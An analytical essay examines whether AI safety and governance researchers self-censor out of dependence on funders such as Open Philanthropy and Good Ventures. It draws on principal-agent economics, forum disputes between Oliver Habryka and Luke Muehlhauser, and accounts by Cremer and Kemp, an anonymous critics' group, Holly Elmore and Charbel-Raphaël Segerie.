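Researchers probably risk least by disputing how dangerous AI is and most by criticizing the donor personally, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure and one of Open Philanthropy's most outspoken critics, wrote in 2024 that it would never ask grantees to avoid controversy, but that those who failed to take the hint would get less money. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance grantmaking, replied that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways. Both could be right, because people who want an evaluator's good opinion may hold back even if the evaluator welcomes dissent.

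### Caution without threats

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) describes a worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Employers judge it from results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and set future pay accordingly. The worker therefore puts in extra effort to look able. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they are not fooled on average, but a worker who stopped trying would look less able than he or she is.

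A worker's early results change an employer's estimate of their ability the most. If the employer gives each result as much weight as the initial estimate, the first result moves the estimate halfway toward that result, while the tenth moves it only one-eleventh of the way. The same may be true of opinions if grantmakers treat a paper they agree with as a sign of good judgment. A new researcher would then have more reason to write papers that grantmakers agree with than a researcher with a long record would.

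In Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a manager pays a worker to investigate a question, but can judge the answer only by comparing it with the manager's own impression. A worker who has some idea of that impression will shift the answer toward it. Suppose a researcher's evidence suggests that a dangerous AI ability is ten years away, and the researcher believes the grantmaker expects it in four. The researcher might report seven. The grantmaker cannot tell how much of that number came from the evidence and how much from the researcher's guess about what the grantmaker expects.

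In Prendergast's model, the manager wants the truth, but rewarding good answers encourages the worker both to investigate harder and to agree with the manager. Some employers would therefore do better to weaken the reward. To slant an answer, the worker has to guess what the manager thinks. Open Philanthropy published a great deal about its views on AI, which helped applicants understand its decisions but also showed them what to agree with.

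Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) adds a more public-spirited motive for withholding a view. In his example, an unbiased social scientist advising a policymaker has evidence against affirmative action. If the scientist reports it, the policymaker might take this as a sign of racism and ignore the scientist from then on. If the later decisions are important enough, the scientist will hide the evidence to keep being heard.

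A version with invented numbers shows how this can spread. Suppose a grantmaker thinks that 80% of researchers weigh the evidence, while 20% would call for a halt to AI development whatever it showed. Those who weigh the evidence call for a halt in 10% of cases. When the grantmaker hears such a call, the chance that it came from someone who weighed the evidence is:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 29%

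If half of the careful researchers who favor a halt keep quiet to avoid this inference, the figure drops to 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%, which gives the others even more reason to keep quiet.

### The price of one criticism

Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 a year and is thinking of publishing a criticism of the funder. The researcher values the credit and satisfaction at $2,000 but sees a 5% chance of losing a year's pay. The expected loss is $5,000, so the researcher stays silent. The criticism might save the field far more than $5,000 by improving the funder's decisions, but almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

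The table varies this example. All of the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Chance of losing the money | Amount at stake | Expected loss | Worth publishing for $2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year without pay | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | No |
| A new job within three months | 5% | $25,000 | $1,250 | Yes |
| A year without pay, but less fear | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| A director responsible for 20 salaries | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | No |

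In the last row, the director is risking everyone's salary, so an analyst who is willing to publish could meet resistance from their employer even if the funder would not have minded.

The decision to criticize a funder depends heavily on whether the chance of losing a grant for it is 5% or 1%, and researchers have almost no way to find out. They learn nothing about that chance by staying silent, and a researcher who speaks and later loses a grant cannot easily tell whether the criticism was the reason, because funders often refuse without explanation. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, wrote that his team turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, for many different reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. One of its critics complained of having to predict its grants by a sense of "fashion," because it often didn't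 share its reasons even with grantees.

Statistics would not help much either. Suppose the funder rejects 50% of ordinary applications and 55% of applications from critics. An observer would need about 1,560 applications from critics, and as many from similar people who had kept quiet, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The whole field had 489 FTEs in the September 2025 headcount. An exaggerated fear could therefore last for years without anyone disproving it, and a real penalty of this size could go undetected for as long.

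Explanations would help, and Open Philanthropy did give some to the Center for AI Policy. But comments on the podcast episode *Bandwidth rules everything around me* quote Dustin Moskovitz as saying that critics used any additional information as another opening for attack, and concluding, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." This may have been a sensible way to protect his time, but it left grantees to guess what he would object to.

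### Habryka's claims and what they rest on

Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy would now fund people working on the long-term future only if it did not consider them a public relations risk. In his view, they had to show what it regarded as good judgment in public, avoid annoying its potential allies, and avoid anything that might strain Moskovitz's relationships. He also wrote that it did not want to fund policy work even slightly right of center.

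He labeled these claims as speculation. He was quite confident about the broad trends but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong about the details. His evidence varied a lot from one claim to another.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lightcone could not get funding | First-hand, since he runs it |
| Open Philanthropy was very hesitant about right-leaning work | Conversations with several people at or close to it |
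| An organization could lose all its funding by working on a topic the funder had left | His own organization's experience, confirmation from several staff members, and stories from other groups |
| Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party explained the hesitation about right-leaning work | Inference |
| Most of the field's founders could no longer get money for the work they thought most important | Mostly guesses, some about people who had not applied |

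The third claim would matter most to an ordinary researcher if it were true in general, because someone studying export controls could lose their salary over a colleague's project on the moral status of digital minds. Habryka said staff had told him there were occasional exceptions if the unwelcome topic was only a small fraction of an organization's work. Besides Lightcone, he named two summer programs and several Czech community groups, none of which is a governance institute.

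Some of his guesses now look wrong. He thought, though he was very unsure, that Redwood Research could not have gotten Open Philanthropy's money if it had applied in 2024. The lab has since received more than $70 million, though the funder's policy may have changed in between. Another early AI safety researcher told him it was false that none of the field's founders could get funding. The researcher added that many of them, including the researcher, no longer needed it because they worked for AI companies or governments.

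Habryka's organization had lost its support from this funder, which gave him a grievance but also left him with less to lose by speaking. The theory predicts that public critics will often be people in his situation, while current grantees with the same complaint will stay quiet. It is therefore hard either to dismiss his account as resentment or to treat it as typical.

In the podcast, Habryka said the change happened between mid-2023 and early 2024. He added that a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

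### Advice or pressure?

Another commenter, who worked on AI policy, agreed with much of this but complained specifically that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. The commenter claimed to have seen this happen but did not name the projects, and thought the problem had become less severe over time. The commenter did not object to people "playing politics" and thought Open Philanthropy was entitled to stop funding parts of Habryka's community.

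The same commenter described a culture in which people felt they should check with others before saying or doing anything, and those around the funder criticized action much more readily than inaction. This account is partly observation and partly interpretation. The commenter said the funder would probably respond that the people involved lacked policy experience and could do damage, and accepted that this had sometimes been right.

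*AMA* (Coefficient Giving, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) invited questions about a hiring round at Open Philanthropy. One questioner wrote that the organization sometimes pressed others not to disrupt the status quo. A recent recruit to its AI governance team denied this, but confirmed that people often asked staff what they thought of a planned action, including people the organization did not fund. Staff would say so if they thought the action might be counterproductive.

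Both sides may be describing the same conversations. A grantmaker may mean a mild doubt as advice, but a researcher whose budget is due for renewal may hear it as an instruction. Researchers don't have to ask for a grantmaker's opinion, but if everyone else does, one who doesn't may look reckless.

The two accounts conflict more directly over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which hundreds of experts said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The policy worker suspected the statement would not have happened if its organizer had been closer to Open Philanthropy. The governance recruit had already written that people at Open Philanthropy were excited about the statement and had spent time finding more signatories. That counts against the idea that the funder disliked all bold public communication, but it doesn't show whether someone inside its circle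 would have dared to start the project.

### The funder's answer

In his November 2024 clarifications, Muehlhauser also wrote that it was normal for grantees to disagree with his team, even substantially. He said grantees disagreed with one another very often and sometimes lobbied for nearly opposite policies. According to him, the AI teams spent almost no time advocating particular policies themselves. They had put most of their money into training people and producing basic knowledge because they were so unsure which risks were most serious and what would reduce them.

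He also gave a different explanation for many refusals, which was that Open Philanthropy had limited staff and money. It often turned down work it considered good because another funder was better placed to support it or because other projects took priority that quarter. In the previous year, it had also helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to organizations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The team would pass a proposal on if it suited another donor better.

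Muehlhauser acknowledged that those donors were independent and declined most of his team's recommendations, but said that taken together the recommendations still often led to funding. He also considered Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised, which is surprising given Habryka's description.

Habryka accepted some of this but objected to the emphasis. He thought Muehlhauser's post gave the impression that little had changed, when grantees urgently needed to know what Good Ventures would no longer fund. Muehlhauser answered that a lot had changed, but that he had set out to correct misconceptions and not tried to describe the changes.

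### The dispute over right-of-center work

The claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center is easier to test than most. In November 2024, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024) asked grantees about their experiences, and someone from Manifund reposted Habryka's comment. Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, quoted the claim and wrote "This is false," but gave no evidence.

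Max Nadeau then offered a counterexample, a grant to Civita, a think tank that discussed foreign aid with conservative lawmakers in Norway. Habryka answered that he had meant American politics, where Moskovitz's reputation was at risk. He also complained that an unexplained contradiction from someone as senior as Robinson did not help anyone work out the truth.

To test his claim, Habryka gave a chatbot, OpenAI's o1-preview, a list of the 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had published for 2024 by then. It identified none to a right-of-center political organization in the United States. In answer to a follow-up question, it classified 11 as left-of-center policy work, about 7% of the grants and 4% of the money. Jeff Kaufman, another participant, pointed out that it had counted campaigns for more housing as left-wing, although they have supporters in both parties, and seemed to have done the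 same with animal welfare and global health. Habryka also had a low opinion of the answer. None of the 11 grants was for AI, so the exercise provides almost no evidence about whether AI policy grants leaned left.

Muehlhauser supplied better evidence. He first wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy work to "several funders." After a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, he confirmed that it had told his team some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and fell far short of the ban Habryka had described. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but no answer appears in the thread.

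He did not think this should affect what people did. His team had looked for such projects for years and found only a few it considered good enough, although millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available. He attributed the shortage partly to the fact that most people in the field were left of center and had mostly left-of-center contacts. Good Ventures also supported work that engaged Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places technology experts in congressional offices of both parties.

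Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan groups and that many of its staff wanted to support more conservatives. But he doubted that a lack of good projects was the main obstacle. He thought the staff did not meet most of the people who could run such projects, partly because of the funder's own earlier choices. He also predicted that Horizon's funding would be in some danger if the public came to associate the organization with the right, but not if the association were with the left.

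In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving said that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures. It also said that such groups have reason to seek other donors, regardless of Moskovitz's reputation, because a group's funding sources affect its political standing. A right-of-center group benefits from donors whom conservatives recognize as their own, just as a group in Brussels benefits from European donors. A conservative analyst might therefore be better off without a Good Ventures grant, if another donor offers one.

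On this evidence, Habryka's original wording was too strong, but he was right that the largest donor had limits it had not explained publicly. A researcher needed to know about those limits before taking a job at a conservative institute. David Mathers, one of the participants, saw nothing wrong with a donor refusing to fund ideas he thinks are bad, but thought it much more questionable to refuse good work just to keep influence among Democrats. Nobody in the exchange could show which reason applied to Good Ventures.

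### Criticizing AI companies

Researchers had some reason to worry that offending AI companies would also bother the funder. Open Philanthropy had once given a grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser had sat on Anthropic's board. One commenter had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy, fearing the effect on Anthropic, made it harder to advocate AI safety policies in public. The complaint was second-hand, and the commenter gave no examples.

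Muehlhauser's statements did not support that kind of caution. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He thought grantees' senior staff criticized the companies too rarely. Organizations funded on his team's advice regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

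Some readers doubted that such criticism was common, so Muehlhauser later posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. It contained 29 social media posts from 18 accounts, a forum article, an index for which several grantees had graded AI companies on safety, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, on the right to warn the public about AI risks. Habryka questioned two of the names. One was a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect. Muehlhauser agreed that neither this journalist nor a colleague there belonged on the list, because Open Philanthropy had never funded the section. The other worked at the Alignment Research Center, which had received a grant in 2022 and which Muehlhauser said his team would consider funding again.

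After the correction, 27 posts from 16 accounts remain, and some of those accounts belong to Open Philanthropy employees. The remaining posts are enough to show that grantees could criticize AI companies under their own names. Six of them came from Adam Gleave, whose organization, FAR.AI, later received its large three-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, and it doesn't show how many others kept quiet. It also mixes companies together, although Habryka thought the risk differed between them. He believed criticizing OpenAI was safe because Open Philanthropy had no good relationship with the company left to protect after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as its chief executive in 2023. He thought criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky, and that people could safely mix criticism with praise but not tell the company to stop its work.

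One item on the list is a critical article about Anthropic's research on the inner workings of AI models. That is technical criticism, which should be fairly safe by Habryka's account. A better test would compare renewals for grantees who had said that Anthropic should not exist with renewals for similar grantees who had said this only about OpenAI. No one in the debate had that information.

### The premise, the strategy and the donor

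Researchers appear to risk little by disputing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Among the hundreds of dissenting grantees that Muehlhauser mentioned, some doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all. A funder that wants to know whether it is wrong has good reason to pay for such people, especially if they do useful work on testing or security. However, the figure covers everyone the team had funded and may include many academics with secure jobs. A junior analyst at an institute whose mission is to prevent catastrophe might face more trouble from the employer than from the funder.

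People disagree about how free anyone was to dispute the funder's forecasts. One critic called Open Philanthropy politically controlling and thought people would conform on such questions even without any specific punishment. Another member of the community, recalling 2022, thought this was a very wrong description of how people had treated Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

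Disagreement about strategy costs a researcher more funding, but the loss is harder to call a penalty. If a researcher believes that only a public campaign for a moratorium can help, and the grantmaker expects such a campaign to backfire, the grantmaker will probably reject the proposal on what it sees as the merits. The researcher can still hold the opinion but may not be paid to act on it. It would be fair to speak of punishment for dissent only if an analyst's funding suffered because they criticized the funder's strategy in an essay, while they continued to do work the funder values.

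Muehlhauser has encouraged at least some dissent of this kind. In a personal post about Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, he wrote that people who believed some version of it should make their arguments loudly and repeatedly. He thought the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he also credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years. A grant applicant might reasonably conclude that he welcomed public argument but preferred to fund work like theirs.

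Criticism of Moskovitz himself may be the riskiest kind. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its harsh critics, but his best guess was that Good Ventures was much less willing to. He thought that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or his foundation could well affect whether a grant went through, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy would have a much smaller effect. He gave no example of a grantee who had lost money this way. Moskovitz objected that it was too narrow to describe his reasons only in terms of reputation.

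Open Philanthropy's staff also depended on the donor, so they could not fully protect a grantee from his displeasure. Habryka suspected that their judgments were least reliable where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because repeated disagreement would have damaged a relationship they needed. In Prendergast's terms, the grantmaker is both a worker and a manager. A grantmaker may drop a proposal without asking the donor because they expect him to dislike it, and an institute director who expects this may not write the proposal at all.

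## What have researchers written about how dependence affected their work?

Four public accounts describe in some detail how dependence on funders or institutions affected the writers' work. Two come from existential risk studies, which examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and two from people who campaign or brief governments on AI. The writers describe a paper that went through 28 versions, criticism published without names, a resignation, and organizations that toned down what they told officials. None of the writers says that a funder's wishes changed research findings.

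### Pressure not to publish

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2022). They argued that the existing methods of existential risk studies were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they said had historically dominated the field. It draws on utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. In the book version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), they objected that this approach defines existential risk through a moral outlook most people do not share. For example, whether a future without industry would be a catastrophe depends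 on what one thinks humanity should become. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about which risks to accept. They also questioned why researchers preferred to speed up some technologies and slow down others when bans or moratoriums might be simpler, a question that applies directly to AI.

The forum post that introduced the paper, also called *Democratising Risk*, described how hard the paper had been to publish. The authors had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be skeptical. They wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish and whether funders would hold the paper against them and their institutions. They said some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication and had told them privately that criticizing central figures in effective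 altruism would cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The authors considered leaving their names off the paper but decided against it.

They also conceded that they did not know whether the fears were warranted. They kept the scholars anonymous to protect their privacy, so outsiders cannot check what anyone said.

A few warnings among so many reviewers could come from an unusual minority. Suppose only 5% of reviewers would warn a critic about funding. With 20 reviewers, the chance that at least one does so is:

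1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The chance of two or more warnings is about 26%. Who gives the warnings matters more than how many there are, because a single senior scholar can greatly affect a junior author's career.

Several people with influence over grants replied under the post. Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, said it pained him that the authors had worried about money, and offered to fund or otherwise help people who wanted to write in-depth critiques. A grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy."

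The most detailed reply came from someone who was about to join Open Philanthropy after three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates the movement. The commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had steadily made grants to Cremer's institute, and found it inconceivable that the funder would end them over one paper. Open Philanthropy's grants database listed no grants to Kemp's institute. The commenter had spent a lot of time looking for a clear case of a funder punishing criticism and had not found one.

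This is reassuring but not conclusive. Open Philanthropy made the grants to Oxford before the paper came out, so the grants are not evidence of how the funder would react to it. Also, an institute without a grant may still hope for one.

Cremer agreed with much of the reply. Her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would not retaliate, and the scholars who feared otherwise had given her no convincing reason. But she thought the funder's real attitude was only part of the problem, because people with influence over junior researchers' grants and jobs had believed in the threat and acted on it. Junior researchers may learn about the funder's attitude only from supervisors who fear retaliation.

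### Other reasons for the hostility

Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. A commenter writing as Rubi said that it covered too much, asserted conclusions without arguing for them and ignored obvious counterarguments. Rubi thought it would be a terrible sign if people lost funding for criticizing the dominant approach, but entirely reasonable if they lost it for consistently poor work. Cremer answered that nobody expected the field's orthodox papers to address every counterargument.

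Researchers whose paper criticized ideas common in effective altruism reported that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with the movement. They took this as a sign that loyalty was interfering with reviewers' judgment. But people who identify with the movement are also more likely to have studied and accepted those ideas, so honest disagreement could produce the same pattern.

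Some of the scholars may also have used funders as an excuse. One commenter imagined a research director who thinks a new colleague's paper is poor but warns about funding instead, to avoid making an enemy. The commenter offered no evidence that this had happened, and another reader called the story grossly insulting. An insincere warning would still sound the same to a junior author as a sincere one.

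Commenters later discussed the news that Emile Torres, a public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author. One thought this made it easier to see why some readers had read the paper as an attack. Others disagreed about whether leaving out Torres's name, possibly under outside pressure, made the rest of the story less credible.

### What happened to Cremer and Kemp

Cremer (2023) returned to the episode after the collapse of FTX in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox. She wrote that some members of the movement had urged the pair not to publish because they thought the pair's institutions might vanish. She also described about a dozen private messages from people who thanked her for speaking up or admitted that they had been afraid to do so. One correspondent had tried to point out problems and wrote that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not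 be funded." This is the closest the essay comes to reporting actual punishment, but the account is anonymous and names neither the funder nor the project.

In February 2022, Cremer gave MacAskill a list of possible reforms, including rewards for people who disagreed with the movement's leaders. She complained that the movement then ran an essay contest for its critics and left 253 comments on her paper, but changed nothing important. Griffes (2023) linked to her essay on a forum, where a reader writing as JWS thought it raised some very legitimate concerns, despite a few "potshots."

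The paper does not seem to have ended Cremer's funding. More than a year after its release, she was still a doctoral student at Oxford funded by the Future of Humanity Institute, although the institute may have promised the money before the paper came out. The essay also listed Kemp as affiliated with the Cambridge center. The paper became a 50-page book chapter in September 2024. The Oxford institute closed that year because of its conflict with the university, not because donors took offense.

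The main losses reported were time and relationships. These are harder to document than a canceled grant, but a researcher who sees two colleagues lose mentors over a paper may decide not to write a similar one.

### Criticism without names

In January 2023, about ten members of the effective altruism movement anonymously published a critique more than 20,000 words long. Most worked on existential risk, and most either held insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They said signing the critique would endanger their careers, their access to the movement's events and their chances of another grant.

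The group thought the movement welcomed technical corrections phrased in its own terms but resisted criticism of its basic methods or its most prominent people. Funders had said they valued a range of opinions, and the group believed them. But its members also saw which projects received money, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds were and how closely donors and leading scholars mixed socially. They had heard of people being softly censored by their superiors. They expected word of an unorthodox application to spread because the funders knew one another.

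They concluded from this that a researcher with an important idea should rationally put it aside if a funder might read it as a fundamental criticism. Dependence would then have changed the researcher's topic, but the group did not identify any project that someone had dropped for this reason.

Some critics told the researchers that they phrased their own objections as naive questions to raise a problem without appearing to assert it. Others added constant reassurances so that readers would not dismiss them as emotional or overconfident. A reader who does not know about these habits could easily mistake a firm objection for a mild doubt.

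The group's best example was an entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. Its writer warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career. The entry won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's business failed soon afterward. An important warning could still appear in public, but a pseudonymous writer has no reputation to draw on and cannot easily follow up in meetings.

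A former researcher at one of the movement's core organizations objected that the group had given only two examples of people hiding their names, its own critique and the contest entry, and that people cannot publish anonymously and then cite their anonymity as evidence that it is necessary. He had also seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp's paper had received the treatment they described. His counterexamples were Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was well rewarded for criticizing the movement's views on economic growth while still very young, and a popular article that disputed the movement's forecasts about AI.

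The group replied that there will be few examples because fear prevents people from publishing criticism. This is logically sound, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a field without fear would also produce few examples. The two counterexamples are also limited, because they concerned economic and technical questions and neither attacked a donor, so the group could regard them as the kind of criticism the movement had always welcomed.

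Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In another discussion, a commenter complained about how Open Philanthropy had treated a project that also had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The commenter would not name the project or the source, partly to protect their chances of getting Open Philanthropy's money. They later admitted they had partly misunderstood the situation, which readers could not have discovered without those details.

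### Leaving for advocacy

Holly Elmore spent a decade in effective altruism, organizing at Harvard and later working at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She then joined the campaign to pause the development of more advanced AI and now leads PauseAI US. In an appeal for donations for 2026, she wrote that pursuing this cause had forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community she loved, which had been like an extended family.

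Elmore did not say whether her employer or its donors had objected to the campaign, or whether she simply could not do both. Rethink Priorities relied heavily on money from Good Ventures for some of its work, but she did not connect this with her departure. She was clearer about social dependence, writing that she felt she had to choose between her friends and what she believed was right.

She also described being turned down in 2023, when Open Philanthropy gave her reasons for not exploring a pause, either as a policy or as a subject for advocacy. She found the reasons nonsensical and later concluded that its staff had lied to her and were serving Anthropic's interests. Her appeal offered no evidence for this. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes the suspicion understandable, but Open Philanthropy had worried for years about supporting policies that might backfire, and a campaign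 to halt AI development is an obvious example.

One reader suggested that the disagreement came from a few uncertain estimates of how the public would receive a pause campaign, how much safety work people can do inside AI companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore thought it had a deeper cause. In her experience, people in the movement dismissed a pause because supporting one might make them lose their reputation with the industry and their access to it. They had also trained for technical safety work, which had the highest status. If she is right, their opinions would depend on their careers even if no donor ever expressed a preference.

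Another reader found the evidence of hostility mixed. PauseAI US had come close to winning money in the forum's vote on where to donate, and several of Elmore's comments accusing the movement of being too close to AI companies had received strong support. Elmore said the vote had brought in some separate donations. A more sympathetic reader thought people with unfashionable causes had to either stay and keep quiet or stop trying to help with them.

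Elmore gave up her position but did not change her opinion. She still depended on donors, though different ones: PauseAI US had a staff of three and a projected budget of $440,000, and she hoped to raise $1 million. If more supporters of a pause leave research institutes for campaign groups, the researchers who remain will appear to outsiders to agree more than before, even though nobody has changed their mind.

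### Softer language in public

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a think tank that discusses AI risks with policymakers in France and at international institutions. In mid-2026 he wrote that staff at many other think tanks talked freely with him about existential risk, but that almost all of these organizations obscured the subject in public.

His main example was a joint submission to an international consultation. About ten organizations prepared it, and most of them had signed an earlier call for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The organizations wanted the document to help them gain access to officials, and worried that officials would dismiss all of it if it mentioned a danger those officials did not believe in. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding what to do and pushed for the text to name the risks. It then refused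 to sign and sent its own submission.

CeSIA had made similar choices. When it redesigned its website, someone persuaded the staff to remove the page about risks. CeSIA also dropped a detailed explanation of the dangers from the FAQ for the red lines campaign. Segerie later regretted both decisions because he thought officials would not defend a policy without understanding the reason for it.

Segerie did not blame funders for this. The organizations were protecting their access to officials, and a think tank with a large endowment might do the same. He also cited an update to the International AI Safety Report, announced by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, complained that the update did not discuss superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control, and Segerie saw the omission as self-censorship. If it was, a shortage of grants probably doesn't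 explain it, because Bengio is one of the most eminent scientists in the field.

Segerie also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. After a reader corrected him, he accepted that about 7% raised the broader concern that people might lose control of AI. He attributed the low figure partly to self-censorship, but many of the submitting organizations may not share his concern. The joint submission is better evidence of self-censorship, because he knew what some of its signatories thought in private.

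Segerie believed that funders found research safer to support than advocacy, and that new research organizations therefore got started more easily. He also asked funders to stop rejecting projects because someone else was already talking to the same officials. In his experience, this could mean that one person had given those officials one talk three years earlier. He acknowledged that his own think tank did the kind of work he wanted funded, and advised readers to discount his opinion accordingly.

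### What changed in each case

The table sorts the four accounts by what the writers did differently.

| Account | What changed | What people feared losing | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Kemp | The decision to publish became slow and costly, but they went ahead | Grants for themselves and their institutions | Existential risk studies |
| The anonymous group | Tone, and whether to sign | Jobs, grants and access to events | Mostly existential risk studies |
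| Elmore | The decision to stay | A job and a community | Advocacy |
| Segerie | Tone, and whether to join a public statement | Officials' attention | AI policy advocacy |

None of the four accounts describes a philanthropic funder altering a piece of AI governance research. Segerie's is closest in subject, but it concerns how organizations present risks to officials, not how they investigate those risks. The anonymous group said researchers had reason to avoid certain topics but gave no example. Nobody in the table reports changing a conclusion.

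Money and employers have affected research in other cases, but not through a philanthropist's opinions. The Rethink Priorities team that reconsidered its questions after FTX collapsed was reacting to a loss of money. Miles Brundage and another former OpenAI employee described limits set by a company, which has a commercial interest in how the public sees its products.

Oliver Habryka's broader claims about grantees are weak testimony because they were mostly about other people. Testimony that money made no difference is just as weak, since Luke Muehlhauser, who gave such assurances, was a grantmaker, not a grantee. Cremer's remark that Open Philanthropy's staff had seemed tolerant is more persuasive because she was criticizing the funding system at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter them, but it still reflects only one researcher's contacts with a few people.

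### Who writes and who keeps quiet

The number of published accounts says little about how many researchers have held back. Suppose the field has 500 researchers and four of them publish complaints. If 200 have held back and 2% of those are willing to write about it, there will be four accounts:

200 × 0.02 = 4

If only 20 have held back but 20% of them write, the number is the same:

20 × 0.20 = 4

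The problem affects 40% of the field in the first case and 4% in the second. A reader cannot tell which is true from the four accounts alone.

Fear reduces the number of accounts of dependence, because someone who stays silent to protect a grant would endanger it by explaining the silence. People who have lost a job or a grant are more likely to write, since they have a story to tell and less to lose by telling it, but they may remember a refusal as more political than it was. A researcher who has worked for ten years on one funder's money without trouble has little reason to write about it, and such an account would probably get little attention.

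The private messages that Cremer received have the same problem, because frightened people are more likely than contented ones to write to a well-known critic. A dozen messages prove that some people were afraid, but not that fear was common. But some people may have been too cautious to write even to her.

The changes people report are also a biased sample. Leaving a job on principle is visible and reflects well on the person, while toning down a report is easier to deny, and the writer may regard it as good judgment. A researcher who admitted to changing a conclusion to please a funder would discredit that work and perhaps everything else they had published. Some may not know they have done it, if they gradually came to believe what was convenient. The lack of such admissions is therefore weak evidence that conclusions do not change.

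None of the writers who signed their names was a junior analyst at a governance institute on a short grant due for renewal. Elmore had already left her job, Segerie runs his own organization, and Cremer was a student whose paper was not specifically about AI governance. The anonymous group hid its members' names.

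## How can dependence be told apart from honest agreement?

Researchers and their main funder may choose the same topics for at least four reasons. The researchers may fear losing money if they choose differently. They may have weighed the same evidence as the funder and reached the same conclusions. Employers may have hired people who already agreed with the funder. Or the topics may be so clearly important that most competent researchers would choose them anyway.

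A list of publications would look much the same in all four cases. The differences should appear when a researcher's circumstances change, such as their job security or source of funding.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a researcher at a grant-funded institute studies export controls on advanced AI chips, and the institute's main funder also considers export controls important. The table shows what to expect next under each explanation.

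| Explanation | The researcher gains tenure | The researcher leaves the field | The researcher finds a funder with other priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Returns to other interests and disagrees more openly | Voices opinions held back until then | Stops deferring to the old funder and may start deferring to the new one |
| Shared beliefs | Carries on as before | Keeps the same opinions | Carries on, unless the new grant pays for something else |
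| Hiring of the like-minded | Carries on as before | Keeps the same opinions, and the institute hires a similar replacement | Carries on, but the new funder's other recruits think differently |
| Merit of the topic | Carries on until the evidence changes | Others take up the topic, including people the funder does not pay | The new funder comes to support the topic too |

Greater security alone should change what a researcher does only if fear is the explanation. Hiring is the hardest of these explanations to detect, because everyone in the field can be sincere while the field as a whole leans toward the funder's views. An investigator would have to look at rejected applicants, or check whether newcomers' opinions change when a different donor starts paying for fellowships.

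Outsiders' research choices help show whether a community favors a subject for its merit or because of shared beliefs. If export controls are an important subject, economists and security scholars who have never taken the funder's money should study them too. If only members of one community study them, their agreement may come from common assumptions, which can be sincere and still wrong.

Real careers rarely provide such clean comparisons. The few governance researchers who get tenure are older and better known by then, which could make anyone more outspoken. Someone who joins an AI company exchanges one set of pressures for another. Someone who leaves after a quarrel may exaggerate how much they held back.

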